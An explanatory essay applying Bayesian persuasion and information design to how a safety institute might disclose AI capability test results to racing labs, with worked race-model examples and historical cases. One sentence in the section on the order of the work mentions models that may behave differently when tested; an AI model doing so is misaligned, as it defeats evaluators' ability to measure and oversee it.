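# Designing What to Disclose about AI Capabilities: Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design in AI Races

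## What a capability disclosure regime is and what its designer controls

A capability disclosure regime is a set of rules that determine who learns what about the abilities of advanced AI models, and when. Such rules matter whenever a public body tests models from competing developers. Suppose a safety institute runs the same tests on two unreleased models from rival developers, and they score 71 and 58 out of 100. The institute can publish both scores, so that each developer knows who leads and by how much. It can publish only the average, 64.5. Readers would then learn roughly how far the field has come, but they could not tell whether the two models are close, because scores of 66 and 63 have the same average. The institute can also brief each developer privately and tell them different things, or say nothing and leave both to guess.

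The institute does not order anyone to do anything under any of these options, but a developer may treat its remaining safety checks differently if it believes its rival is three points behind rather than thirteen.

### Labs, tests and the race between them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw or finish a research task that would take a specialist a day. The result is an estimate. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes this point about regulators, who lack direct access to a model and can only infer compliance from its behaviour on a finite set of test items. Frontier labs, or labs for short, are the companies and state projects that build the most capable models. The designer is the regulator or safety institute that chooses what information the labs receive.

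Labs are in a race when much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this by giving each team a score equal to its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore gain speed by dropping precautions, but this makes disaster more likely if it wins. In what follows, racing means cutting safety work to gain speed, and holding back means completing the safety work even though it slows development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also ties racing to a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use the word for development at maximum speed. They contrast it with "pacing", in which the leader stops at a chosen distance above a safety threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch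 up.

Pacing AI development became a public issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it and the heads of other American labs voiced support. One obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is a firm's fear that its competitors would keep going while it held back. That fear depends on a belief about the rival, and labs have little evidence for such beliefs because a rival's internal models can be well ahead of its released ones. A designer with access to test results can influence labs only by changing these beliefs.

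### When information helps and when it hurts

In a simple example, the capability gap between the leading lab and its rival is equally likely to be wide or close. A lab must choose between racing, which has a payoff of zero, and holding back. Holding back brings the lab a private gain of 0.55 if the gap is wide, since it can finish its safety work and still win, and a loss of 1 if the gap is close. The figures come from *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), where a firm decides whether to invest when the economy may be in a good or a bad state. Here, holding back replaces investing.

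Without news the lab races, because holding back would bring it 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.225 on average. If it could learn the gap for certain, it would hold back only in the wide case and would expect 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Free information can never make a lone decision-maker of this kind worse off, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

With two labs that argument fails, because neither can make the other ignore the news. Suppose both are now more confident and put the chance that the gap is wide at 70 per cent. Without news, each holds back, because doing so has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.085, which is better than zero. Suppose also that a lab loses 2 whenever its rival races, because a careless rival can cause an accident that harms both. If the designer publishes the gap, the labs hold back when it is wide and race when it is close. Each then expects 0.7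 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.215, which is worse than the 0.085 it would expect if neither learned the gap. If only one lab learned the gap, its expected payoff would rise from 0.085 to 0.385.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gave an early statement of this split between private and social value. He imagined a community of identical people who own claims to corn, with a good harvest more likely than a bad one. If one of them secretly learns which harvest will come, he can trade at the old prices, and his expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210. If everyone learns it, prices move at once, everyone ends up with the same holdings as before, and expected utility stays at 9.537. Public news can even do harm when people own different things and hear it before they have traded, because it adds a risk about who will be rich to the risk about the harvest. Risk-averse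 people would therefore pay an outsider to withhold the news until the market had opened.

Hirshleifer found that public information can still be useful once people can also invest, because news of the coming harvest lets them put resources where they will be useful. A community has to weigh that gain against the added risk. The risk he described comes from lost insurance, while the damage in the race comes from what a rival does after hearing the news. But a designer faces a similar trade-off. A test result that leads a lab to repair a dangerous model is valuable, but the same result may lead a rival lab to decide that it cannot wait.

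### Beliefs, disclosure rules and commitment

What a lab believes before it receives a message is its prior, and what it believes afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other: take the probability that a state and a message occur together and divide it by the total probability of the message. Return to the even prior, and let the institute report "wide" whenever the gap is wide and also in a quarter of the cases in which it is close. A lab that hears "wide" then reasons as follows:

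P(wide | "wide") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

A lab that hears "wide" assigns probability 0.8 to a wide gap. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, so the lab holds back. A lab that hears "close" knows that the gap is close, and races. The message "wide" arrives in 62.5 per cent of cases, so the average posterior is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior, so a designer can make a lab more optimistic on some occasions only by making it more pessimistic on others. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the beliefs a designer can produce.

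The instruction the institute followed in this example is a disclosure rule, which is fixed in advance and specifies who receives which message for each possible evaluation result. Theorists also call it a signal or an information structure. The rule can require full publication, total silence, or something in between, such as pooling some results under one message, adding noise, or sending different messages to different labs.

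Commitment is the designer's ability to bind itself to the rule before it sees the results. In the example, the institute wants labs to hold back, so whenever it saw a close result it would be tempted to report "wide". A lab that expected it to do so would learn nothing from the message, keep its prior of one half, and race. The institute gets more restraint by promising to report most close races truthfully, if the labs believe the promise.

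Kamenica and Gentzkow used the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much such a promise can achieve. The judge initially believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she acquits everybody, and with complete evidence she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor must report his findings in full but can choose the investigation, so he can pick one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows how and why he designed the investigation.

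With several labs, a prediction also needs an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each lab does the best it can given its beliefs and what the others do. In Bergemann and Morris's order of moves, the designer commits to a rule before the true state is determined. The players then learn what they can on their own, receive their messages and act. The designer never needs to know the state, as long as the messages depend on it. A doctor who orders a blood test is in this position, and so is an institute that writes its publication policy before the first model arrives.

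The designer chooses the content, precision and audience of the messages, but not the labs' payoffs or actions, and it cannot take away what the labs already know. In Bergemann and Morris's model, the designer has less influence when players have good information of their own, and none when they already know the state. Their basic theory also assumes that a single designer can use any disclosure rule, that information costs nothing to provide, and that everything happens once. An institute that tests successive models on a budget, alongside other testers, does not exactly meet any of these conditions.

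### How information design differs from its neighbours

Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an outcome easier to reach, or give them information. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game, mostly works through incentives. A fine for skipping safety tests belongs there, and so does a subsidy for computing power spent on safety research. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, state the contrast neatly: the mechanism designer takes the players' information as given and chooses the game, while the information designer takes the game as given and chooses the information. (Their later survey treats information design as a special case of a wider mechanism design problem in which the designer may control both.)

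*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of developers, evaluators and regulators that includes both disclosure and penalties. Under one policy, the regulator reveals some of a developer's private information, such as its internal evaluation results. Under another, the developer promises a certain amount of safety work and pays a penalty if a later check finds that it broke the promise. A real regulator would probably use both policies together. They still need separate analysis, because a penalty makes racing less profitable even for a lab that knows everything, while a disclosure rule would not affect that lab.

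Two other theories, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, concern messages alone. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can prove what it says, so it has to tell the truth, but it can leave things out. For example, a lab may be free to show its test certificate or withhold it, though withholding it tends to raise suspicion. In both theories the sender decides what to say after learning the facts, unlike in information design.

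| Approach | What the designer or sender chooses | When | Why recipients can rely on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | Payoffs and permitted actions | Before play | Messages are not the main tool |
| Cheap talk | Any message at all | After seeing the facts | Only if the sender's interests are close enough to theirs |
| Verifiable disclosure | Which true facts to show | After seeing the facts | The sender can prove them |
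| Information design | A disclosure rule | Before seeing the facts | The sender has bound itself to the rule |

The boundary between these cases is less sharp than the table suggests. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory experiment in which a sender announces a plan for its messages and may secretly revise it after learning the facts. The experimenters set the probability that the message follows the original plan, from zero (no commitment) to one (full commitment). A public institute under pressure from ministers or the labs probably has partial commitment. The theory is still of some use in that case, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that, with one recipient, a sender with full commitment does at least as well as it could in any other communication game. Their solution is therefore an upper limit on what an institute with weaker commitment could achieve through messages alone.

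### Where the ideas come from

The oldest part of the theory is correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 and developed in 1987. A mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations may depend on one another, and every player finds it best to follow its own. Aumann's mediator knows nothing about the world that the players do not. Kamenica and Gentzkow studied a sender who can condition messages on the unknown state but has only one recipient. Bergemann and Morris combined the two in work published from 2013 onwards, which has many players and a designer who knows more than they do. Their solution concept, Bayes correlated equilibrium, covers every outcome that information alone can bring about. They took the name "information design" from Ina Taneva, and one of their examples is a bank regulator who words its stress tests to prevent a run.

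Formal models of AI races developed separately from information design. The report by Armstrong and colleagues, published in a journal in 2016, unexpectedly found that danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that news about rivals can raise or lower risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the result from Armstrong and colleagues. Other recent work leaves information aside. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The race models compare a few fixed conditions, such as secrecy and openness, whereas information design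 searches all possible disclosure rules for the best one.

### The order of the work

To apply that search to AI, a designer has to start with the race, because whether a lab slows down or speeds up on learning that its rival is close depends on the prize, the risks and how much the two dislike losing to each other. The designer then works out what to tell one lab as if it were alone, which gives the basic calculation. Having several labs complicates it, because each must find its recommendation worth following given what it thinks the others have been told. The designer can choose between public and private messages only after accounting for this.

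All of this takes the test results as given, but the designer must first get truthful results from labs that may prefer to look weaker or stronger than they are, and from models that may behave differently when tested. It must also find a way to commit to a rule, or the labs will discount its messages. It can then specify which results to publish, aggregate, delay or withhold. Finally, it must test the rule against other race models and in experiments with people, because a rule that works well under one set of assumptions may do harm under another.

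## How labs respond to news about a rival

Learning that a rival is close gives a lab a reason to cut safety work, because a little extra speed may decide the race. If the rival is far behind, the lab can be careful with less risk of losing. The designer of a disclosure policy needs to know which effect will be larger on average.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues built a simple model of how labs trade safety for performance in a race, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* extends it to races in which luck matters. In the two-lab version, chance gives each lab a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ and does not depend on the other lab's. Each lab then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance in the race is x − s, so each unit of safety reduces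 performance by one unit. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. A lab that drops all its precautions gains one unit of performance. If μ is 0.5, that gain is larger than any possible difference in capability, so even the weakest lab can overtake a fully careful rival. If μ is 2, a strong lab can often finish its safety work and still win.

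In the original model, the lab with the higher performance always wins. The extended model replaces this with a logistic contest, in which a lead in performance only improves the odds:

P(lab 1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)), where k = x − s

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each lab wins half the time whatever it does. A lab with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, 73 per cent if m is 10, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows, the contest approaches the original model. Decisiveness is probably low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

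Each lab chooses its safety level to maximise its expected payoff:

Payoff of lab 1 = s₁ × P(lab 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(lab 2 wins)

The first term covers a win by lab 1, which brings it a prize of 1 if its technology works, which happens with probability s₁. The second term covers a win by the rival, which brings lab 1 a payoff of 1 − η if the rival's technology works. A disaster brings both labs 0, whoever causes it, so it needs no separate term.

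Enmity, written η, is how much a lab loses when its rival wins safely instead of it. If η is close to 0, a lab hardly cares who wins, and if η is 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the competitors are old enemies, or because the technology would give the winner a lasting advantage. Two hostile states each developing a slightly better fighter jet would still have low enmity in this sense, since neither would lose much by coming second.

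A lab that cuts safety raises its chance of winning but makes the win less valuable. If both labs choose the same safety level s, winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − η)s = ηs, where η is the enmity between them. With no enmity, a lab gains nothing by overtaking its rival, and both labs choose full safety.

### What the labs know

How far labs depart from full safety also depends on what they know about their own and their rival's capabilities. The two works compare three conditions: neither lab knows either capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. The solutions are simplest when decisiveness is so high that the best performer always wins.

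If neither lab knows any capability, both choose the same level of safety and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose one of them cuts safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth an extra ηs, so it gains εηs/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The two effects balance when

s = min(1, μ/2η)

This condition is the safest of the three because no lab has learned that it is weak, and a lab with an even chance of winning has a lot to lose by causing a disaster. Few real labs know so little about themselves, although Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers came close because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

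If each lab knows only its own capability, weak labs gamble. When μ is 2, a lab with a capability of 0.3 wins only if its rival is weaker still, which happens 15 per cent of the time. Extra recklessness spoils a prize that the lab would seldom have won, so it costs the lab little. A strong lab expects to win and has more to protect. To find the exact rule, let s(x) be the safety that a lab with capability x chooses, and let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. A cut of ε now raises the chance of winning by ε/(μ(1 − s′)), because rivals also spend part of any extra capability on safety and so lie closer together in performance. The cost is ε times the existing chance of winning, x/μ. Setting gain equal to cost gives ηs = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

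s = min(1, x/(1 + η))

If both capabilities are public, the size of the gap determines what the leader does. Call the gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other lab would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − η)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, and no further, because beyond that point its rival would rather overtake. Solving s − Δ = (1 − η)s gives

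s = min(1, Δ/η)

When η is 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.5 or more is completely safe. At a gap of 0.1, its safety is only 0.2, however capable it is. So publication has opposite effects on different pairs of labs, as two examples with the same enmity show.

| Capabilities of the two labs | Leader's safety if each lab knows only its own capability | Leader's safety if both capabilities are public |
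|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |

Publication raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80 per cent for the two strong labs, but lowers it from 50 per cent to zero for the weaker and more unequal pair.

### Why the ranking reverses

An institute that writes its disclosure rule in advance does not know which pair it will face, so it has to average over all possible pairs. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the average risk is one minus the winner's average safety.

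With private knowledge, the stronger lab wins and its average capability is 2μ/3, so the risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) when μ ≤ 1 + η. With public knowledge, the average gap is μ/3, so the risk is 1 − μ/(3η) when μ ≤ η. For larger values of μ, some winners reach full safety and add nothing to the risk, which becomes (1 + η)²/(3μ²) with private knowledge and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) with public knowledge. The results for η = 0.5 are as follows.

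| Chance of disaster | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.50 | 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78 | 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67 |
| μ = 2 | 0 (both labs choose s = 1) | 2.25/12 = 0.19 | 0.25 − 0.25/12 = 0.23 |

Publication is safer than private knowledge when capability matters little, but riskier when it matters a lot. Under private knowledge, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which requires both labs to be weak. As capability matters more (higher μ), the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μ². Under public knowledge, a disaster requires only that the two labs are close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

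Comparing the two formulas for large μ shows where the ranking changes. Publication is riskier when

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / 3η

When η is 0.5, the threshold is 1.67. The journal version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and the August 2023 manuscript both give this condition with (η + 1) cubed instead of squared, which is almost certainly a mistake. The cube would raise the threshold to 2.42, making publication safer at μ = 2, but the model's strategies give a risk of 0.23 there when knowledge is public and 0.19 when it is private.

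The squared formula applies only when μ is at least 1 + η. If enmity is above about 0.62, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge throughout that range, and the ranking changes at a μ below it. At the maximum enmity of 1, the two are equally risky up to μ = 1, and public knowledge is riskier above that.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves. But they doubted that outsiders could do much to control what teams know. They also warned that secrecy can damage the trust that labs need to reach an agreement.

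Adding labs usually raises the risk of disaster. With five labs, μ = 2 and η = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 0.20 with no information, 0.44 with private knowledge and 0.45 with public knowledge. But when μ is higher and knowledge is private, adding labs can lower the risk. At μ = 4, the risk is slightly lower with five labs than with two, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

### When luck matters

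All these figures assume that the smallest lead decides the race, which gives labs the strongest possible reason to reduce safety. In the logistic contest, if two labs know they are equally capable, each lab's chance of winning rises by m/4 for each unit of safety it gives up, at least for small cuts. Balancing that gain against what the lab loses by being less safe gives a safety level of min(1, 2/(mη)). With η at 0.5, both labs are fully safe if m is 4 or less. Their safety falls to 0.4 at m = 10 and 0.1 at m = 40, and approaches zero as m grows. A report that two labs are level could therefore be very dangerous in a predictable field, where m is high, though harmless in an uncertain one.

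Labs that know only their own capability react less to a change in decisiveness than labs in a close public race. They do not know when they are close, and they expect a gap between winner and loser wide enough that a little more luck barely changes who wins. When decisiveness falls, they raise their safety more slowly, and public knowledge can become the safer condition. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* reports a simulation with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9 in which private knowledge is riskier when m is below 6 and public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6.

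The switch at 6 applies only to those settings. In the limit of extreme decisiveness, the formulas for the same μ and η give a risk of 0.20 with no information and about 0.495 with either private or public knowledge, so publication is no longer more dangerous than private knowledge. A figure in the August 2023 manuscript marks this point of equality. At μ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, publication is safer than private knowledge even in the limit. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, concluded that publication is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. This is correct, but high decisiveness is not enough, since μ and η matter too.

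In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used this result to explain why leading AI labs had published their capabilities and still invested in safety, which one would not expect from the original model. When progress is even moderately uncertain, a small gain in speed may not be worth the added risk of an accident. This explanation is plausible, but others, such as low enmity or fear of regulation, would fit equally well. They also cautioned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

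Labs act on how decisive they believe the race is, and an outsider can also change that belief. If an institute publishes a smooth curve relating spending to test scores, labs may conclude that spending a little more will reliably put them ahead, even if the institute names no lab. *Designing What to Disclose about AI Capabilities* similarly warns that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress can increase risk. It suggests that future work could consider a lab that cuts safety because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even though the lab itself does not.

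### When the loser can also cause harm

The basic model assumes that only the winner's safety matters, which is hard to accept for AI because a lab that comes second may still run dangerous tests or release a dangerous model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* therefore makes overall safety depend on both labs, with a weight of γ on the winner and 1 − γ on the loser. When enmity is high, every lab invests less in safety as the loser's weight grows, because more of the benefit goes to its rival. With no information, μ and η both at 0.5, and very high decisiveness, moving from γ = 1 to equal weights lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.375 and raises the chance of disaster from 0.50 to 0.625.

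Under equal weights, a lab's own safety counts even if it loses, so the weakest labs become more careful if enmity is below its maximum. The moderately strong labs then take the most risk, and they are more likely to win than the weakest labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should in this case focus more on highly capable labs, for example by helping the leader with safety knowledge.

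The model leaves out the option to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, includes it. Two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, that state may risk using an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is too weak to have much chance of winning, a close race is more dangerous than a wide gap. A lab that learns it is behind may therefore become more reckless instead of giving up.

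### The historical record

Some Cold War cases provide a rough check on the theory. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first such missile in 1958 and quickly built more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* treats this as a case of private knowledge, in which a state that thought it was weak took risks it might have avoided if it had known the truth.

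The later missile build-up fits the model less well. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. If a known lead encourages restraint, the build-up should then have slowed, but the American force grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case is also an awkward test because the model describes a race to be first with a new technology, while most of the build-up involved making more of an existing one.

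The Soviet satellite Sputnik is the example of public news in a close race. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme low priority, but made it urgent after Sputnik's launch in October 1957. An American attempt failed in December, and the first success came in January 1958, only four months after Sputnik. This supports the claim that a public demonstration can speed up a close rival. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the authors concede that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than many other technology races.

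South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled the first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without provoking a similar effort by its rivals. The paper classes this as a small gap that secrecy kept harmless, but South Africa was not close to the superpowers in any ordinary sense, and it is unclear who would have raced against it. The paper's last example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states such as Argentina and Brazil have not tried to close a large and well-known gap in nuclear weapons. The treaty also offered them civilian technology, and a weapons programme would have risked international retaliation, so knowledge of the gap was only one reason for restraint.

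The early atomic bomb programme illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb. Secrecy and spending then increased, and in 1945 the project went ahead with its first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The war was also intensifying, so it is hard to separate the effect of greater certainty from that of greater enmity. The cases show that the model's forces are plausible, but they cannot establish how large those forces are or where publication turns from helpful to harmful.

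### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI labs' safety policies provide more direct evidence that news about rivals matters to them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the development of its models to safeguards, with a new version that dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

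Anthropic's condition for pausing depends on the capability gap. It resembles the behaviour of the leader in the public race, who is careful when the gap is wide and cuts safety when it is narrow. If an institute published scores showing that a rival had almost caught up, the condition could stop being met. The effect would depend on how large a gap counts as significant and on how far the company trusted the scores over its own estimate.

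The OpenAI clause concerns what a rival has released and how well the rival has protected it. An institute could affect whether this condition is met by publishing safeguard test results, without revealing who is ahead. Good results might help because, in the payoff formula, losing to a safer rival is less bad. With η at 0.5, losing to a rival whose safety is 0.2 is worth 0.1, while losing to a fully safe rival is worth 0.5. A lab that learns its rival is careful has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to cut corners. Bad results would have the opposite effect.

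### What remains for the designer to choose

Neither race model explains how labs get their information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* takes each information condition as given and leaves voluntary disclosure and spying to later work.

A real institute could not create all three conditions. The safest one is mostly unachievable, because an institute cannot make labs forget what they already know about themselves. The exception is when a test reveals something the lab did not know, such as a dangerous ability its staff had missed. But withholding that result would also prevent the lab from fixing the problem.

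Many other rules lie between private knowledge and full publication, and the running example helps show why they matter. It reduces the gap to two values, wide and close. In the race model, a natural dividing line is the gap at which the leader becomes fully safe, which is 0.5 when η is 0.5. If μ is about 1.71, the gap is equally likely to fall on either side of that line, as in the example. The probability of disaster is then 0.264 under full publication and 0.257 under private knowledge. These averages are almost equal, although publication makes every wide race safe and increases the risk only in close ones.

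An institute might therefore want to reveal wide gaps and hide close ones. But if labs knew that it announced only wide gaps, they would take silence to mean that the race was close. The institute would have to report some close races as wide, as the earlier rule did in a quarter of close cases.

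## Designing a message for one lab

If an institute reports some close races as wide, its "wide" message becomes less reliable, and if it does so too often, the lab will ignore the message and race. Under the best rule, the institute reports close races as wide as often as it can without causing the lab to ignore the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow developed a general method for finding this rule. The method is easiest to follow with a single lab whose rival's behaviour stays fixed.

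### How often a close race can pass as wide

In the running example at even odds, holding back gives the lab a payoff of 0.55 if the gap is wide and −1 if it is close, while racing gives it 0. Suppose the institute wants only that the lab hold back, whether the gap is wide or close. It then judges each disclosure rule by the probability that the lab holds back.

That chance is 0 under silence, 0.5 under full disclosure and 0.625 under the earlier rule, which reported a quarter of the close gaps as wide. To do better, the institute can raise that quarter to a larger share q. A lab that hears "wide" will hold back as long as the gain from the wide races covers the loss from the close ones:

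0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × q × 1 ≥ 0

The largest share that satisfies this is q = 0.55. The lab then hears "wide" and holds back with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775.

Bergemann and Morris call this kind of condition obedience, meaning that a lab must find a recommendation worth following given what it learns from receiving it. At q = 0.55 the lab is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent recipient does what the designer prefers, but an institute that doubts this could use a share of 0.54 and lose almost nothing.

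### The same answer from a graph

A disclosure rule affects the lab only through the posteriors it produces and how often it produces each one. The posteriors, weighted by those frequencies, must average to the prior, so choosing a rule amounts to splitting the prior into posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this to find the best rule with a simple drawing instead of a search over all possible rules.

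We can plot the institute's payoff against p, the lab's belief that the gap is wide, which ranges from 0 to 1. The lab holds back when 0.55p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, or when p is at least 1/(1 + 0.55), about 0.645. The institute's payoff is therefore a step function, equal to 0 when p is below this threshold and 1 when p is at or above it.

A rule with two messages gives two points on the step, one for each posterior. Its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. Full disclosure joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, so with a prior of 0.5 the height is 0.5. The rule with q = 0.25 joins beliefs 0 and 0.8, which makes the line steeper and raises the height to 0.625. Moving the right-hand end further left keeps raising the height until that end reaches the edge of the step at 0.645, where the height is 0.5/0.645 = 0.775. Past the edge, the lab races after both messages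 and the payoff falls to 0.

The concave envelope is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never passes below the payoff graph, like a string stretched over the top. Its height at each prior is the most that any rule can achieve there. In this example, it rises in a straight line from 0 to the edge of the step, then stays flat at 1. With a well-chosen message, the institute can do better than silence where the envelope lies above the step, but not where the two meet.

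The drawing also gives the reporting rule. The ends of the best line are the posteriors 0 and 0.645, and they average to 0.5 only if the posterior is 0.645 with probability 0.775. A lab with that belief still assigns a 0.355 chance to a close gap, so 0.355 × 0.775 = 0.275 of all races are close but reported as wide, which is 55 per cent of the close races.

Under the best rule, a lab that races is certain that the gap is close. If the institute sometimes sent "close" when the gap was wide, it could send "wide" in those cases instead, making that message both more frequent and more convincing. A lab that holds back is only just willing to do so, because otherwise the institute could send "wide" in more of the close races. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both results.

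They also show that the institute needs no more messages than the lab has actions. Suppose it used twenty grades, twelve of which led the lab to hold back. It could merge those twelve into one, because a lab that would hold back after each of them would also hold back if it knew only that the grade was one of the twelve. Finer grades may be useful to other readers, but they cannot make a lone lab hold back more often.

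### What the lab believes beforehand

At a prior of 0.7 the lab holds back without any message, so silence achieves a probability of 1 and full disclosure only 0.7. The ranking of the two policies changes at the edge of the step:

switching prior = 1/(1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.645

Below this value, publication is better than silence, and a partly revealing rule is better than either. Above it, publication can only do harm, but the institute need not be completely silent. At a prior of 0.7, for example, it could confirm up to 22 per cent of the wide gaps and say nothing otherwise, and the lab would still hold back every time.

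*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a similar switch in Lazear's model of speed traps. Unpredictable patrols make drivers obey the limit everywhere if there are enough of them, but have no effect if there are too few. Patrols that always cover the same places slow drivers only there. Partly predictable patrols work best when speeding is tempting enough for random patrols to fail.

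An institute therefore needs to estimate what labs already believe, which it will seldom know precisely. The table shows the chance that the lab holds back under four policies, including the 55 per cent rule, which is best at even odds.

| Prior belief that the gap is wide | Silence | Full disclosure | Report 55% of close gaps as wide | Best rule for this prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.62 |
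| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.865 | 1 |

If the institute thinks the lab's prior is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the 55 per cent rule is a sensible compromise. The lab holds back with an average probability of 0.82, compared with 0.5 under silence and 0.6 under full disclosure. But the rule fails completely if the prior is 0.4. Hearing "wide" then raises the lab's belief that the gap is wide to only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55) = 0.55, so the lab races whatever it hears. Full disclosure avoids this, because a lab that knows the gap is wide holds back whatever its prior.

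### From random reports to a pass mark

A public body does not need to randomize whether it reports a close race as wide, and is unlikely to do so. Real gaps come in many sizes, and Kamenica notes that when the state can vary continuously and the recipient has only a few actions, a designer loses nothing by using a fixed rule instead of a random one. A school uses a similar rule when it gives the same grade to students of different ability.

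Suppose a gap of 10 points or more counts as wide, and close gaps are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The institute could announce only whether the leader is at least 4.5 points ahead. This pass mark groups 55 per cent of the close gaps with the wide ones, so the lab holds back with the same probability of 0.775. The announcement is always true, and the lab knows the pass mark. A coarse statement such as "the leader has a clear advantage" works the same way if the institute has published what it means by "clear".

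A pass mark can even be better than a random rule. The loss from holding back is probably smaller when the gap is 9 points than when it is 1. If the loss falls steadily from 2 at a gap of zero to 0 at a gap of 10, its average is still 1, but the institute can fill the upper group starting with the close cases where the loss is smallest. The mark can then fall to about 2.6 points, which puts 74 per cent of close gaps in the upper group and raises the chance of holding back to 0.87.

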